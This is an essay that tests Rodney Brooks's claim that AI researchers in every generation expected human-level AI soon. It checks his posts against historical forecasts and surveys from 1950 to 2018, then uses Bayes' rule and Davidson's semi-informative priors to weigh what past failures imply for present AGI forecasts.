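# Rodney Brooks's claim that every generation of AI researchers thought human-level AI was near

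## What Brooks wrote, and where

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued in blog posts since 2017 that artificial intelligence (AI) has seemed close to matching human intelligence for as long as the field has existed, and that today's forecasts repeat an old mistake. He recalls in his *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) that he became a graduate student in AI in January 1976, twenty years after the field got its name. According to the technology blogger Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025), Brooks held a post at MIT from 1984, directed its AI Lab from 1997 to 2003 and the larger laboratory that replaced it until 2007, and has worked at several robot companies, including iRobot, Rethink Robotics and Robust.AI.

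Human-level AI means a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work a person can. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the current name for roughly the same goal, and superintelligence means AI well beyond human ability in all areas. Definitions vary, and Brooks's is demanding. Replying to a commenter on his post *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019), he says that a system that can't do things people can learn to do, such as driving a car, is not as general as a human and so is not AGI. His definition therefore includes perception and physical skill as well as intellect. Someone who counts only desk work could predict a much earlier date than Brooks without disagreeing with him about the state of the technology.

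### The July 2018 essay

The obvious place to look for the claim is Brooks's four-part essay "Steps Toward Super Intelligence". He published all four parts on 15 July 2018, according to his series index, *Future of Robotics and Artificial Intelligence*. In Part I, *How We Got Here*, he sorts the history of AI into four approaches.

Brooks dates symbolic AI from the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where the field of AI got its name. Symbolic AI programs reason over stored statements such as "every cat is a mammal". Brooks points out that such a program would run just as well with "g0537" in place of "cat". Only the person using the program connects the symbol to actual cats.

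Brooks gives neural networks five dates, from 1954 to 2006, because researchers kept dropping the idea and returning to it. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results and converts the total to a value between zero and one. Training changes the weights slightly after each mistake. Brooks grants that this works surprisingly well, but he thinks people read too much into it. In 2014, for example, a Google program captioned a photograph as young people playing Frisbee, but it could not have answered whether a person can eat a Frisbee.

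In traditional robotics (from 1968), the machine builds a geometric model of its surroundings and then plans a route through it. An early example, the Stanford Cart, took about fifteen minutes to move one meter. Behavior-based robotics (from 1985), Brooks's own contribution, has no central model. It runs many simple links between sensing and acting at the same time, as he supposed insects do. At the end of Part I, he gives each of the four approaches eight or nine points and a human child six hundred, admitting that some of the scores are subjective.

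Brooks first suggests that the rest will take a hundred years or more, then wonders about two hundred or five hundred, and settles on "hundreds of years" by comparison with other slow sciences. His only remark that touches on the history of expectations is that, after 62 years of trying, all the necessary breakthroughs are apparently due "only just right now". This is sarcasm about 2018 and does not describe what anyone expected in 1958 or 1978.

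The essay does not list failed forecasts by Herbert Simon, Marvin Minsky (both founders of the field) or anyone else. It mentions Minsky for his 1954 thesis, the 1961 paper whose title Brooks borrows, and a 1969 book that stalled neural network research, but not for any forecast. Its closest example of a failed forecast comes from physics, where controlled fusion has been "forty years away" for more than sixty years.

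Brooks is annoyed with a few small groups that have adopted the name AGI, and with commentators outside the field who announce that superintelligence is imminent, not with ordinary AI researchers. He does attribute the goal of human-level intelligence to researchers in general. He writes that all four approaches ultimately aimed at it, and he cites his own 1990 paper to show that the ambition is not new. This is one of the places where a summary of Brooks can easily go wrong, by treating a goal held for sixty years as a prediction that it would soon be reached.

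The other three parts are about what remains to be done. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test*, Brooks calls the question of what would count as AGI "murky" and offers two jobs as tests. A robot would look after an old man at home for years as he grows frailer, and a planner would design a hospital dialysis ward as though nobody had ever built one. *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today* covers seven abilities that he judged very hard for the AI of 2018, including handling objects, reading a book and debugging a program. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV, Things to Work on Now*, he proposes four goals modeled on children: the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language understanding of a four-year-old, the dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. He thinks reaching all four would be a small part of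 the way. The only forecast he mentions in Part IV is Alan Turing's 1950 prediction of how well a machine would imitate a person by 2000.

Brooks does start from a missed forecast in a lecture with nearly the same title. In the abstract, on the page for Metacast's *Strachey Lecture* (2018), he recalls Turing's estimate that sixty people working for fifty years could program such a machine. He still calls the people who believe that superintelligence is around the corner "pundits".

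### The April 2018 post and its comment thread

Brooks had dealt with the history directly a few months earlier, in *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"* (2018). Turing's estimate of sixty programmers working for fifty years comes to three thousand programmer-years. Brooks reckons that the world has put at least a million person-years into AI research since 1956, and that the field is still nowhere near its early hopes. He makes two statements about what researchers themselves expected, and they are in tension.

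In one passage, Brooks discusses "blocks worlds", the simulated scenes of wooden blocks on which AI researchers tested their programs for decades. These scenes let them study planning or language without first solving vision. According to Brooks, researchers used them because they could make progress there on problems that would matter for human-level intelligence, which they did not think was "just around the corner". Later in the same post he writes that the founding researchers of the 1950s and 1960s never came near human-level AI, though at times they believed it was "not so very far off".

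The two statements can both be true, since the founders may have been hopeful at some moments and sober at others, and work on blocks worlds lasted long enough to employ people who had never shared the early hopes. But the statements can't both support the claim that everyone was always optimistic. A third remark makes it even harder to attribute that claim to Brooks. In April 2018 he wrote that almost all AI researchers want to build safe human-level AI, but that most are "sanguine enough to understand that that goal is a long way off", which was also his own view.

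Brooks's closest wording in 2018 to the claim now attributed to him is in the comments. A reader who worked as an analyst objected that sixty years without a breakthrough are weak evidence about the next few decades, and pointed to the recent jump in image and speech recognition. Brooks answered that there had been plenty of breakthroughs in those sixty years. The reader replied that machines able to reason and judge across many domains were not that far off. Brooks agreed that the field would get there eventually, unless humans turn out not to be smart enough, and wrote, "It always seems very close to people just entering the field." He added that it had seemed so for more than sixty years, and that the newcomers had all argued that now really was the time.

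Brooks made the claim in a quick reply to a stranger and gave no names or dates to support it. His authority for it comes from having watched new people enter the field since 1976. For the two decades before that, he had to rely on what others wrote and told him.

### Brooks's own dates

Brooks gave 2200 as the year for AGI in the journalist Martin Ford's 2018 book of interviews, where the eighteen answers averaged 2099. In *AGI Has Been Delayed* he wrote that he wished he had said 2300, the year he had since been using in his talks. When a reader asked how he had worked that out, he replied that he chose it to show the "absolute inanity" of predicting when we will understand intelligence. So 2300 is better read as a criticism of such predictions than as an estimate. From 2018 on, he has consistently put AGI at least a century away, and probably several.

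He has also overstated how unusual his pessimism is. In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, from about 2020, Brooks says that in expert surveys he usually predicts a wait ten or twenty times longer than the second most pessimistic person. Ford's numbers don't fit that. Without Brooks, the average of the eighteen forecasts moves only from 2099 to about 2093, which is 75 years after the book. At least one other person must therefore have expected a wait of 75 years or more, and Brooks's 182 years is less than two and a half times that. In the same post he is uneasy about forecasts of "just two, or three, or seven decades". Seven decades is longer than a working lifetime, so his claim about earlier researchers depends a good deal on what he counts as near.

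Brooks's position has hardly changed since. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), his prediction for a robot that understands people as well as a six-year-old does is still "not in my lifetime", by which he means not before 2050.

### The claim after 2018

Brooks made the strongest version of the claim in January 2025. Every New Year's Day he publishes a scorecard of the dated predictions he made on 1 January 2018, and he opens the 2025 scorecard with a passage he labels a rant (Brooks 2025). In it he says that AI is not about to eliminate white-collar or blue-collar jobs, end coding as an occupation, replace truck drivers or scientists, or overturn medicine. He then writes, "Breathless predictions such as these have happened for seven decades in a row." Each time, he says, people thought they had found the secrets of intelligence and that the rest was a matter of scaling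 up.

This is broader than the 2018 reply because seven decades covers the whole history of the field. It is also looser, because "such as these" refers to the list, which is mostly about occupations. If a prediction that radiologists will be out of work in five years fails, that doesn't show anyone was wrong about the date of human-level AI, since a machine could put radiologists out of work while falling far short of it. The examples Brooks discusses nearby are of this kind: the talk after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, IBM's medical plans for its quiz-playing system Watson in 2011, and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's remark about radiologists in 2016. Brooks also writes "people" without specifying which people, and some of those he has in mind are company executives.

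Brooks has an explanation for why people keep expecting human-level AI soon. *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017) opens with the "hysteria" at the time about how powerful AI would become and how quickly. In his 2025 scorecard, he identifies four of the seven sins as the ones at work now. People see a machine do one thing well and assume it has the wider competence a human would have. They treat what they can't explain as magic, and so assume it has no limits. They expect everything to improve as fast as computer chips have. They forget how slowly businesses adopt new technology. None of these errors is specific to AI researchers, which may be why he now writes about people in general.

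Brooks's wording is more careful a year later, in the 2026 scorecard. He writes that the current excitement is about two technologies, large AI models and humanoid robots, and that people assume these will deliver every competence anyone might want. He says all the hype cycles he has witnessed in fifty years have followed this pattern. He uses "hype cycle" to mean a wave of excitement about a particular technique, followed by disappointment. He claims only what he has seen himself, and he does not say when anyone expected human-level AI.

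### Three claims that are easy to confuse

It is possible to get three different claims out of these posts, and they need different evidence.

The boldest version of the claim is that AI researchers in general, in every generation, thought human-level AI was near. One generation of mostly cautious researchers would refute it. Brooks came closest to this version in 2025, but he wrote "people", not "researchers". In April 2018 he wrote the opposite about the blocks-world researchers and about most of his colleagues at the time.

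The claim about newcomers is narrower. Testing it would require forecasts from several periods, sorted by how long each forecaster had been in the field, and Brooks provides no such data. But the claim does help with the puzzle in the April post. Nearly everyone in AI in 1956 had only just entered the field, so if newcomers are more optimistic, one would expect roughly what happened, with hopeful founders followed by more sober successors.

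The remaining claim, about waves of excitement, is the easiest to establish, since a wave needs only some enthusiasts and an audience, even if most of the field is doubtful throughout. For the same reason, it is the least threatening to a present-day forecaster. If most researchers did not share the excitement of the earlier waves, then a period in which most of them expect human-level AI soon would be new, and the expectations that were disappointed before would have been those of a minority.

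## What AI researchers forecast from 1950 to 2018

Later accounts have often changed the best-known early forecasts about AI, so Brooks's claim has to be tested against what researchers wrote at the time. The most useful guide is a history by Luke Muehlhauser (2016) for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder that wanted to know whether past hype was a reason to discount new forecasts. Muehlhauser read or skimmed several histories of AI and found the original sources of many published predictions to read them in context. He calls the work incomplete and unsystematic.

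### Turing in 1950, and Brooks's version of him

Turing (1950) proposed a game to replace the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator questions a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing believed that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. He also thought that by the end of the century people would talk of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

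Turing predicted that the interrogator would be right at most 70% of the time, so the machine had to win only about 30% of games. Brooks reverses this in *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"*, where he writes that Turing gave the machine a 70% chance of fooling a person. Even a perfect imitation would win only 50% of games, because an interrogator who couldn't tell the two players apart would still be right half the time by guessing. To win 70%, a machine would have to seem more human than the person it was playing against.

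Brooks also says Turing believed that a machine could think as well as a human by 2000. Turing's 1950 forecast was more modest, since passing as human for five minutes with an average questioner is far short of human-level AI. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot reports that Turing said in a 1952 BBC radio discussion that it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred, which means 2052 or later. Proudfoot describes him as almost alone on the side of the machines in the debate of the time, so the early 1950s don't look like a period of general optimism either.

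### The founders, 1955 to 1970

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for ten men and two months to find out how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans and improve themselves. They expected a "significant advance" on one or more of these and gave no date for human-level AI. The proposal does not support the common story that the founders of AI expected to solve the whole problem in one summer. McCarthy did hope for more than the proposal promised. Muehlhauser cites his 2006 remark that the workshop had fallen short of his expectations because AI was harder than the founders had thought.

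Herbert Simon and Allen Newell made four bolder predictions in a banquet address that Simon gave to a society of operations researchers on 14 November 1957, published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, would discover and prove an important new theorem, and would write music that critics found to have considerable aesthetic value. They also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs or of "qualitative statements" within the same period. In the address, they warned that there were still very few successful programs of the kind they had in mind. The blog Conversable Economist reproduces the four predictions in *1957: When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020).

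All four predictions are narrower than human-level AI, and the chess one came true in 1997, thirty years late. But they were arguably about more than chess or music. According to a 1983 history that Muehlhauser quotes, the early researchers believed that whoever got to the essence of great chess playing would have got to the core of human intellect. Simon and Newell went on to say that the range of problems machines could handle would match the range of the human mind "in a visible future". That is a forecast of human-level AI, and although it gives no date, Muehlhauser thinks they probably meant the next few decades, given the ten-year predictions around it.

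In 1960, Simon wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People often date this sentence to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book. Muehlhauser doubts that it was about human-level AI, because Simon goes on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, finds the same idea in Simon's 1960 essay on whether machines would manage the corporation, and thinks its predictions have held up remarkably well.

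This defense of Simon is weaker than it looks. As Langlois explains, comparative advantage depends on who is relatively better at a task, so a person can have one even over a machine that is better at everything. Simon makes the same distinction when he says that machines would be technologically able to do any work but that people would still have jobs for economic reasons. So although he did not predict mass unemployment, he does seem to have predicted something close to human-level AI by 1980, and he was wrong.

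The British mathematician I. J. Good went further than Simon, and Muehlhauser's quotations show that Good's predicted dates moved later. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, so it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989. He expected such a machine to design a better one and set off an "explosion" of progress. In 1962 he put this at 1978. By 1970 his date for a machine far beyond any human was 1994, give or take ten years, which was fifteen years later than the central date of his 1959 guess.

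Marvin Minsky (1927–2016) said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In 1967 he wrote more definitely that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" and few parts of the intellect would remain beyond machines. The 1967 forecast is probably the best single piece of evidence for Brooks's claim about the early years, because Minsky wrote it himself, it has a rough deadline in the 1990s, and it is about intelligence in general.

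### The quotation in *Life* magazine

Darrach (1970), in the magazine article *Shaky, the first electronic person*, quotes Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being would arrive in three to eight years. It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and a few months later its powers would be "incalculable". Darrach adds that other researchers found this timetable a little wishful, and that "give us 15 years" was a common remark.

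Minsky denied having said it. For the denial, Muehlhauser cites two histories of AI and an interview published in 1997. One of the histories reports that Minsky wrote a long rebuttal, and in the interview Minsky called the quotation "made up". There are other reasons to distrust the article. Bert Raphael, who helped lead the robot project it describes, said that Darrach never saw a demonstration because the team was changing computer systems throughout the visit. Darrach also misspells Shakey, the robot's name, and calls Alan Turing "Ronald".

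Minsky's denial is not conclusive. Muehlhauser did not find a copy of the rebuttal, and Minsky may have remembered his past views in a flattering way. In a later interview he recalled telling the film director Stanley Kubrick that computers in 2001 would speak well but probably not understand much of what they said, which is hard to reconcile with what he published in 1967. But the 1967 text is enough to show that he was an optimist, and a disputed quotation from an unreliable article adds nothing to that evidence. The "15 years" remark comes from the same reporter and deserves the same caution. The disputed quotation has continued to circulate. The Los Angeles Times (1997) printed it as Minsky's words in the same year that he called it invented.

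### The doubters of the 1960s

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, signed the Dartmouth proposal with McCarthy and Minsky, but in 1963 he wrote that the problem of machines becoming smarter than people was "a long way in the future", if it ever came up. At a 1961 panel, McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, to be more hopeful. When Minsky offered to bet on what computers would eventually do, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it.

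Muehlhauser looked for other pessimistic forecasts by AI scientists of the period and found none. Shannon may not have been the only pessimist, however. Most early AI papers contain no forecast of when human-level AI might arrive, and a researcher who thought it was far off had little reason to bring it up. The published forecasts of the 1960s therefore probably make the field look more optimistic than it was, though nobody can now say by how much.

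### A more cautious field, 1972 to the 1990s

The earliest known survey of the field dates from 1972. Donald Michie, a leading British AI researcher, published the results in 1973. Sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence predicted when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. According to Muehlhauser, 27% of them expected this within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years (the total is 101% because of rounding). They do not seem to have been asked how confident they were.

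Whether this survey supports Brooks's claim depends on what counts as near. Only about a quarter of the field expected human-level AI within 20 years, but a majority expected it within 50. The survey also came just as optimism about AI was starting to fade, so the same people might have given earlier dates in 1965.

In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a report that the British government used as grounds for ending AI funding at all but two universities. A reader commenting on Brooks's April 2018 post quotes McCarthy from the debate that followed. McCarthy told the critics that the situation with general-purpose robots of human-quality intelligence was "in even worse shape than you think", because nobody had yet found a general way to describe the everyday world in formal terms. He thought this was the real difficulty, not the huge number of possibilities a program has to search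 through.

In 1977 McCarthy said that human-level AI needed conceptual breakthroughs and would take "five to 500 years". Minsky was saying something similar by 1981, and in 1982 he told the journal *Science* that AI was one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on. So two of the most prominent optimists of the 1960s had become more cautious within about fifteen years. From his reading of the histories, Muehlhauser concludes that most of the field had too by the mid-1970s.

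Excitement returned in the early 1980s with expert systems, programs that apply the decision rules of human specialists in a narrow area. One of them, R1, configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving it an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Interest then declined. Communications of the ACM reports that attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986 and reached its low around 1999.

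Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement about AI in the early 1980s was mainly about useful narrow products, although it looks like the sort of episode Brooks has in mind. The evidence is mixed. Japan announced a ten-year plan in 1981 to build "intelligent computers", and *Fortune* asked in 1982 whether researchers were on the threshold of a breakthrough. But the rest of the article was about how hard it was to get even simple programs to work. Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI Lab, worried in it about "romantic expectations". The term "AI winter" comes from a 1984 panel at which senior researchers warned their colleagues against overselling.

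A later search for published forecasts of human-level AI found only three by individuals between 1971 and 1992, two from the roboticist Hans Moravec and one from the AI scientist David Waltz. Both men based their dates on projections of when computer power would match an estimate of the human brain's, a method that had little to do with expert systems.

### Brooks's 1988 column

In *AI: great expectations*, a column for a manufacturing trade magazine, Brooks (1988) wrote that the expert-systems boom had just collapsed and that neural networks were the new fashion. They had been in fashion once before, he wrote, and in 1962 a distinguished Stanford professor had predicted that programming would be obsolete by 1963 because users would talk to neural networks in English.

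In 2025 he republished the column with a commentary. He had reread the paper he guessed he had meant, by the engineer Bernard Widrow. Widrow had used analog circuits to build artificial neurons called ADALINEs, which had 16 inputs each, and connected six of them to an IBM computer. The machine had 102 adjustable weights. After eight months the team discovered that a quarter of the weights had not been adapting, largely because of bad soldering, but the machine had still learned to make complex distinctions between patterns. Widrow planned to expand to about 1,500 weights over the next year.

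The paper ends with a vision of a computer that people would teach rather than program, using "the language of men". In the part Brooks quotes, Widrow does not mention English or say that programming would be obsolete by 1963. A programmer would still choose the training examples. Brooks infers that he himself had taken "the language of men" to mean English and had assumed that the next year's machine would understand it. He admits "overstating" what Widrow had said, but still thinks the vision was wildly premature, since it needed decades of work and over a billion times as many weights.

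Brooks deserves credit for checking, publishing the result and linking to the paper. But the error, like the one about Turing, favors his argument. Both times, a cautious or vague statement became a bold prediction with a number attached. Two cases are too few to show a habit, but they are a good reason to check the originals before accepting his summaries of what people used to believe.

### Collections and surveys, 2005 to 2018

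In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed 95 predictions that gave a date for AI and found that the most common ones put it 15 to 25 years in the future. This was true of experts and non-experts alike, and the predictions looked much like earlier ones that had already failed. On the face of it, this strongly supports Brooks, because it suggests that forecasters always expect human-level AI in about twenty years.

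The sources of these forecasts are a problem. Muehlhauser examined a later version of the same collection, with 65 forecasts. Only five were by the earliest AI scientists. Another 18 came from a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and 23 came from interviews that one blogger conducted in 2011 and 2012. Those two sources, neither of them a sample of AI researchers, supplied nearly two-thirds of the forecasts. The other 19 came from elsewhere (Muehlhauser writes 29, but that would bring the total to 75). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, had paid contractors to assemble the original data, and Muehlhauser suspects that people from a different social circle would have found different forecasts. Much of the collection also relied on secondary sources, and he found that these often did not match the originals.

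A collection like this can show that people who publish dates tend to choose ones about twenty years away, but not that most researchers in each generation would have agreed with them.

Surveys are better for that purpose, but Muehlhauser knew of none between 1972 and 2005. Brooks cites several from the 2010s in a 2019 post, where he argues that people really do say AGI is just around the corner. His best evidence is a survey at a 2018 conference on human-level AI, in which 37% of respondents expected it in five to ten years. He admits that the conference had "more large hats than cattle", and its attendees are likely to be more hopeful than their colleagues. He also mentions a Future of Life Institute survey that gave a date around 2050, and the average of 2099 from Martin Ford's interviews.

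Brooks calls Ford's experts "wildly optimistic" on average. He argues that a machine with human-level intelligence could drive a car, and Chris Urmson, who once led Google's self-driving project, expected driverless cars to take 30 to 50 years to phase in. Brooks may be right that 2099 is too early for human-level AI, but eighty years away is not near, so the forecast isn't an example of the mistake he describes.

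*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a larger survey that also suggests human-level AI was decades away. It collected answers from 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task within 45 years. When the question was about automating every occupation, which sounds very similar, the estimate rose to 122 years. Answers that depend so heavily on wording are weak evidence of what the researchers firmly believed, but neither figure suggests that most of them thought human-level AI was close.

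### How the three versions of the claim hold up

The broad version of Brooks's claim, that AI researchers in every generation thought human-level AI was near, is false. Simon, Minsky and Good thought so in the 1960s, and McCarthy probably did too, but Shannon did not, and nobody surveyed the rest. In Michie's 1972 survey, about a quarter of respondents expected human-level AI within 20 years. Hardly anyone published a predicted date over the next two decades, and the researchers Grace surveyed expected human-level AI to take several decades. The broad version is true only if "near" can mean fifty years or more, which would make it a weak criticism.

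The claim about newcomers is unproven. Grace and colleagues found that a researcher's seniority did not predict when they expected human-level AI, which counts against the claim, though only for the 2010s. For earlier decades, the only evidence is a few suggestive anecdotes. The computer designer Danny Hillis visited MIT's AI Lab as a freshman in 1974 and wondered whether general intelligence could be far off, but when he returned as a graduate student, the problems were "looking more difficult". At the 1984 panel, the moderator said the unease was among researchers who had been around for more than about four years. Brooks noticed the same pattern in 1988, when old-timers seemed less taken with neural networks than new converts were. But Minsky had been working on thinking machines for well over a decade when he made his most confident forecast in 1967.

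Brooks is right that AI has gone through repeated waves of excitement, but not all of them were about human-level AI. In the wave from 1956 to about 1973, leading researchers seriously predicted it. The expert-systems wave was mostly about commercial software. The hype cycles Brooks discusses in his 2025 scorecard mix the two. The talk after Deep Blue's victory came closest to being about human-level AI, since he recalls people declaring that it was all over for humans, but he names nobody who gave a date. The Watson and radiology predictions were only about medicine. The founders' generation is therefore the only well-documented case before 2018 in which leading researchers set a date for human-level AI and were wrong.

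## What past failures show about present forecasts

Brooks uses the record of failed forecasts to argue that people who say AGI is near deserve little trust. He also believes that AGI is centuries away. These are separate conclusions, because a worthless forecast is not evidence for its opposite. If a forecaster predicts rain every day, her forecast doesn't help anyone judge whether tomorrow will be wet or dry.

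### How much a forecast of near AGI is worth

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence. Here, the revision depends on how much more often researchers would say AGI is near if it were near than if it were far off.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AGI is near, and that researchers would say "near" 90% of the time if it is and 60% of the time if it isn't. In 1,000 such situations, AGI would be near in 100, and researchers would say so in 90 of them. It would be far off in the other 900, and researchers would still say "near" in 540 of those. They would be right in 90 of the 630 cases where they said "near", so hearing them say it should raise the person's belief from 10% to about 14%.

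If researchers always say AGI is near, someone who gave near AGI a 10% chance before hearing their forecast should still give it 10% afterward. The forecast would be evidence against near AGI only if researchers were more likely to make it when AGI was far off, and Brooks doesn't argue that.

Past failures also help estimate only one of the two probabilities. Because nobody has built AGI, the forecasts whose deadlines have passed can show how often researchers say "near" when it is far off, but not how often they would say so if it were near. The 0.9 is therefore a guess.

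Researchers saying that AGI is "near" is stronger evidence if they have not always said so. Muehlhauser concluded that they had not, at least after the early 1970s. Suppose researchers say "near" 90% of the time when AGI is near and only 20% of the time when it is far off. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that AGI is near should then raise that to 33% on hearing them say it. Brooks wrote in 2018 that most AI researchers knew the goal was a long way off. If many of those people now say it is near, they have changed their minds, which is more informative than repeating what they always said.

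The number of forecasters matters too, but only if they reach their views independently. With the original probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, five independent forecasts of near AGI would raise a 10% belief to about 46%. Five people copying one another would add little more than one person. Brooks suspects a good deal of copying, and in his 2025 scorecard he blames herd-like behavior on the fear of missing out and on what he calls the fear of "Being A Wimpy Techno-Pessimist And Looking Stupid Later". If he is right, a sudden shift of opinion across the field is weaker evidence than the number of people who changed their minds suggests.

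### What the years without AGI show

The years of failure are also evidence about AGI itself, whatever anyone forecast. The simplest way to use this evidence is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. For AGI, the rule assumes that each year of research has the same unknown chance of success, and that every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely before any research begins. Each year without success then makes the high values less plausible.

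After n failed years, the chance of another failure next year is (n + 1)/(n + 2), the chance of a failure the year after that is (n + 2)/(n + 3), and so on. When these fractions are multiplied together, most of the terms cancel. The chance of at least one success within the next m years comes to:

m / (n + m + 1)

By 2018, AI researchers had been working for 62 years. The rule gives them a 10/73 chance, or about 14%, of succeeding within the next ten years, and a 50% chance by 2081. That is a long wait, but much shorter than the centuries Brooks has suggested.

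However, Davidson (2021) points out in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* that the rule gives the founders of AI a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% in their first ten. Big research projects almost never succeed that fast. The figures also depend on the arbitrary choice to count each year as one attempt. If each month counts as an attempt instead, the chance of success in the first ten years rises to 99%.

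Davidson's remedy is to replace the 50% with a more sensible first-year chance, f. The formula becomes:

m / (n + m + 1/f − 1)

The table below applies it to four values of f. The first row is Laplace's original rule.

| First-year chance (f) | Chance within ten years, as of 1956 | Chance within ten years, as of 2018 | Year by which the chance reaches 50%, as of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 91% | 14% | 2081 |
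| 1/100 | 9.2% | 5.8% | 2179 |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 2.7% | 2379 |
| 1/1000 | 1.0% | 0.9% | 3079 |

If the chance of achieving human-level AI in the first year is set at 1/300, 62 years of failure lower the ten-year chance only from 3.2% to 2.7%. Someone who expected a wait of centuries in 1956 would not have been surprised by the failures and would have learned little from them. In 2018 that person would still think it would take about 360 more years to reach a 50% chance of success, mainly because of what they believed in 1956.

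The same formula gives the first-year chance implied by each of Brooks's dates. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2200, the first-year chance was about 1/120. If it has a 50% chance of arriving by 2300, the first-year chance was about 1/220. Neither figure is unreasonable, but someone who accepted them in 2018 should still have given AGI a 3% to 5% chance of arriving within ten years.

### Davidson's choice of starting point

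Because so much depends on the first-year chance, Davidson tried to estimate it by comparing AGI with other things. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Like Muehlhauser before him, he was working for the Open Philanthropy Project.

He thought the most informative comparison was with ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field has set out to build. His eleven examples took a median of 75 years. Because all eleven had succeeded, he lowered his estimate to allow for the failures he had left out, and arrived at a 25% chance of success within the first hundred years of work, which corresponds to about 1/300 in the first year.

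Davidson reasoned that technologies that transform work and society are rare, which suggested a figure below 1/130. He also reasoned that scientists were trying to build about ten such technologies in 2020, and that a method implying several successes per decade would be absurd. This put the upper limit at about 1/100. Mathematicians solve a notable open conjecture with a probability of about 1/170 per year. This comparison had the best data, but he considered it the least relevant. He called all four arguments fairly weak and settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate.

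With that estimate, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 was 4%. But counting in calendar years gives 1960, when the field was tiny, the same weight as 2020. Davidson therefore also tried counting each 1% increase in the total amount of AI research ever done as one attempt. Assuming that AI research was growing by 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole, he got a chance of 8%.

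When he instead counted each 1% increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system, his central estimate was 15%. He assumed that the price of computing would fall a hundredfold by 2036, and that training the most expensive system would then cost between $100 million and $100 billion. He combined all three methods, allowed for some probability that AGI is impossible, and estimated 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other assumptions he found plausible gave 1% to 18% for 2036 and 5% to 35% for 2100.

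These results give Brooks some support, since a 20% chance of AGI by 2100 means it would probably take longer than that. But Davidson concluded that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence that it won't arrive by 2036. He argued that to put the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5%, someone would need to have expected, before research began, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

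A reader commenting on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, an illustrated guide published by Epoch AI (2022), called the model "useless" because AGI has no clear-cut first attempt. Research doesn't work like repeated rolls of a die, but Davidson argues that assuming it does makes less difference than it seems to. He also simulated a process in which researchers must complete several steps in order, which makes success in the early years very unlikely. After about fifty years, the yearly chance of success in this simulation was within a factor of two of the original model's. The simulation assumed nothing about how many steps were left, so someone who knew that several hard ones remained could reasonably give a lower figure.

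A bigger limitation is that Davidson deliberately left out most evidence, including what AI systems could do. He imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956 and heard each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that AGI had not arrived. Anyone who has seen what the systems can do has better evidence. In 2021 Davidson thought this evidence should lower his near-term figures because the best systems were still far from AGI, but such evidence could raise them as systems improve.

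### "This time it is different"

One objection to using the record against today's forecasts is that until somebody builds AGI, every forecast whose date has passed is a failure, however close researchers may be. The same was true of forecasts about detecting gravitational waves until physicists succeeded in 2015. Another objection is that people remember bold forecasts better than cautious ones, so they quote Minsky much more often than Shannon.

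Another objection is that past failures give people good reason to distrust new forecasts but don't show that human-level AI isn't near. Neural networks succeeded after a similar loss of trust. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, a post from August 2026, Brooks recalls that people declared them dead many times in the sixty years of research that led to large language models (LLMs), the networks behind today's chatbots. Anyone who had judged neural networks by their record in 2005 would have failed to predict their later success.

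The third objection is that conditions have changed. Davidson estimates that the price of computing fell by a factor of about a hundred billion between 1956 and 2020. If AI research grows by 11% a year, the total amount ever done doubles about every seven years, so roughly half of the work done by 2018 would have been done after 2011. In *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"*, Brooks draws the opposite lesson from past effort. He writes that thousands of researchers had worked on the problem for 62 years, and that "We are not at any sudden inflection point." This was a fair answer to journalists who thought serious work on human-level AI had only just begun, but Brooks writes as though researchers had spread their effort evenly over the whole period.

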